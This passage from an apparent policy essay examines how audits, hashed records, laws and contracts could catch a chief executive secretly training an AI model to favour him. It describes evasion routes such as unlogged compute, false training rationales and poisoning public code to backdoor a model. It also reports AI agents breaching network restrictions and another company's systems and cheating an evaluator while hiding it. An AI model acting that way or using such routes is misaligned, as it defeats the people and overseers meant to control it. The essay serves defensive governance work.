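- The data for a small training job mention the company's leaders or owners, or senior politicians.

The second alarm is needed because the chief executive could have the model trained on computers that keep no records. Comparing total computer use with the records would probably not expose this. If the company uses ten million chip-hours a month and its meters are accurate to 1%, 100,000 chip-hours could go unnoticed, and training on 400 conversations might take only a hundred. An auditor can instead pick servers at random and hash the models on them. If the altered model is on 5% of the servers, checking 60 gives about a 95% chance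 of finding it. The chance is much lower if the chief executive puts it on one server and steers a single journalist's questions there.

The chief executive could also give a false reason for the training, such as making the model more polite. The record would then contain a false statement alongside the data that disprove it. If he gives the order only orally, the engineer has to choose whose name to enter. An engineer who leaves out the chief executive will have to explain the 400 conversations alone, which is a good reason to name him or refuse the order. The chief executive could also edit the system prompt instead of changing the training, so prompts need the same records.

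The design is weakest against data from outside. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher who put a backdoor into a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek by placing malicious text in public code collections that the company used for training. A chief executive could have a friend publish a few hundred malicious documents and wait for the company's ordinary data collection to pick them up. The change record would show only a routine job, because nobody at the company would have ordered it for the executive's benefit. Records of where each document came from could help investigators later, but they wouldn't set off an alarm.

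Somebody must also be able to act on an alarm. Here the audit firm phones the company the same day. If it has no satisfactory answer within 48 hours, it tells the audit committee and the regulator, and any two holders of the key can open the record. Customers' contracts forbid them to install a new model until the audit firm has certified that the model's records are complete, which the firm has 14 days to do. A government department could insist on such a clause when it buys AI. Forethought considers contracts between governments and AI companies especially promising. The chief executive can still train the model and use it inside the company, but he can't quietly deploy it in a government department.

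### What secrecy justifies

Companies have good reasons to keep training records private, since the records contain trade secrets and perhaps customers' data, and a thief could use them to copy the model. A company can commit itself to a record without revealing it by depositing a hash of the record. But if the record said only "approved by the chief executive", an outsider could guess that phrase, hash it and confirm the guess by comparing the two hashes. The company should therefore add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and keep the number secret until it produces the record. Outsiders then can't check their guesses against the hash.

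If the company arranges the hashes in a tree, as in the certificate logs, it can also prove that one record is genuine without showing the others. Gomez and colleagues suggest further protections, such as letting auditors read sensitive material only in a closed environment and for a limited time.

So secrecy is a weak reason to refuse to deposit a hash. It is a better reason to limit who may read the record, but someone must have the right to read it. The contract or law has to name that person, set a deadline for producing the record, and penalize refusal, for instance by counting the missing record against the company, as happened with the missing messages in the FEMA case.

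Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies describe their safeguards against insiders only to regulators, because a published description could help a malicious employee get around them. That makes sense as a defense against an engineer who plans to steal a model. But the chief executive already knows the safeguards, so secrecy does not protect against him, and it keeps the public from noticing when he weakens them. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) offer a sensible compromise that lets a company classify the contents of a decision record but never its existence.

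### Who could act in late 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from their own use of the models. They must also report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. The company therefore writes the rule that binds it, much as Nixon's Justice Department wrote the regulation on dismissing Cox.

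The European Union's AI Act binds developers, but its Code of Practice applies only to companies that sign it. Other companies must show in another way that they comply with the act. Signatories agree to protect their models against insider threats and to tell the EU's AI Office how they use those models. It is less clear whether the act itself covers a model that a company uses only internally.

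| Recipient | Duty or pledge to inform them | What they can do | Main weakness against a chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Signatories of the EU code must arrange for the board to receive assessments of risk management | Dismiss him | He may control the votes that elect the directors |
| Employees | None in general; SB 53 protects some who report | Refuse, object or report | The protection covers few subjects |
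| Internal auditors | Usually voluntary | Examine records and report to the board | They depend on the board's support |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary pledges | Look and warn | They cannot stop anything |
| Regulators | Periodic risk reports and reports of serious incidents | Investigate and seek penalties | The company decides much of what to report |
| Public | Published plans; voluntary release of prompts | Complain or stop using the product | They can't check what the company runs |

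The board's independence matters most because it is the only recipient in the table that can remove the chief executive. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work on how hard it is to keep auditors independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders. They also found little evidence that outside checks on AI companies extend beyond particular models and security practices to governance as a whole.

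SB 53 protects employees who manage the risk of serious safety incidents from retaliation if they report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could cause harm such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who reported that the chief executive was making a model protect his reputation would probably not be protected, unless the change also broke the company's published plan. A company could close this gap by promising in the plan not to train its models to favour its leaders. It would then face legal consequences for breaking the promise and could only withdraw it publicly.

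In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. If the companies keep these promises, the evaluators could see far more than the public does. But neither pledge is legally binding, and a chief executive who wanted to hide an order would probably keep it from ordinary employees, and so from evaluators with the same access. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that outside evaluators can currently look and warn but have no power to stop a company. The pledges are still useful as a warning, since a company could not later expel its evaluators unnoticed.

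Regulators have more formal power. SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 400 conversations would probably not qualify, so a regulator might learn of them only from an employee, an auditor or a deposited record that it has the right to open.

Expert staff can also see evidence and misread it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of another company's systems. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 stored records of its own tests and found three cases of unauthorised access to real organisations' systems,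 and later a fourth. The records became useful once somebody had a reason to search them. Both companies wanted to know what their agents had done, but a chief executive has no reason to order a search for his own misconduct.

### Fewer witnesses and less time

Every recipient except the public learns most of what it knows from people inside the company, and AI could reduce the number of those people. Suppose 40 people work on a training process, and each has a 5% chance of noticing an improper change and reporting it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. If AI systems replace all but four of them and report nothing, the chance falls to about 19%. Each of the remaining four would need a 40% chance of noticing and reporting the change to restore it to 87%. Real colleagues share information and fears, so the figures would differ, but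 losing most of the witnesses would still matter a great deal.

AI could also do some of the monitoring, since a program can read every change record and no human reviewer could. Forethought proposes that AI systems alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup. But the chief executive can have the company's AI trained not to report misconduct. An auditor would do better to use a model from a rival company, which the chief executive doesn't control. This fails if one company is so far ahead that its rivals' models cannot interpret what the leading company's models are doing.

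Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the awareness and independence to scheme on someone's behalf, though later models might have both. OpenAI's agents have since cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. This makes it riskier to rely on an AI system as the only witness, though it does not show that the agents were loyal to anyone.

The shortage of time may be harder to fix. Gomez and colleagues put the average gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so an annual audit would miss two or three releases. Anthropic used an early version of its model Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, 42 days later. A company that reports every three months could start using a model and finish a project with it between two reports.

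Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long to check it. If building takes 30 days and checking takes 90, a secretly loyal model could have helped to build three successors before the auditor finished. Faster audits would help, but the surest remedy is a rule that no model may work on its successor until its own check is complete. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading when prices move by a preset amount, so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic.

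In this example, the rule would delay each of the company's new models by at least 60 days, while its rivals would not have to wait. A company acting alone might soon drop the rule for ordinary commercial reasons, so a law would probably be needed to make it last. The chief executive could also cancel a voluntary rule. But if the outside audit firm had to record the cancellation before the model could start work on its successor, the firm, the board and the regulator would learn of it while they still had only one model to examine.
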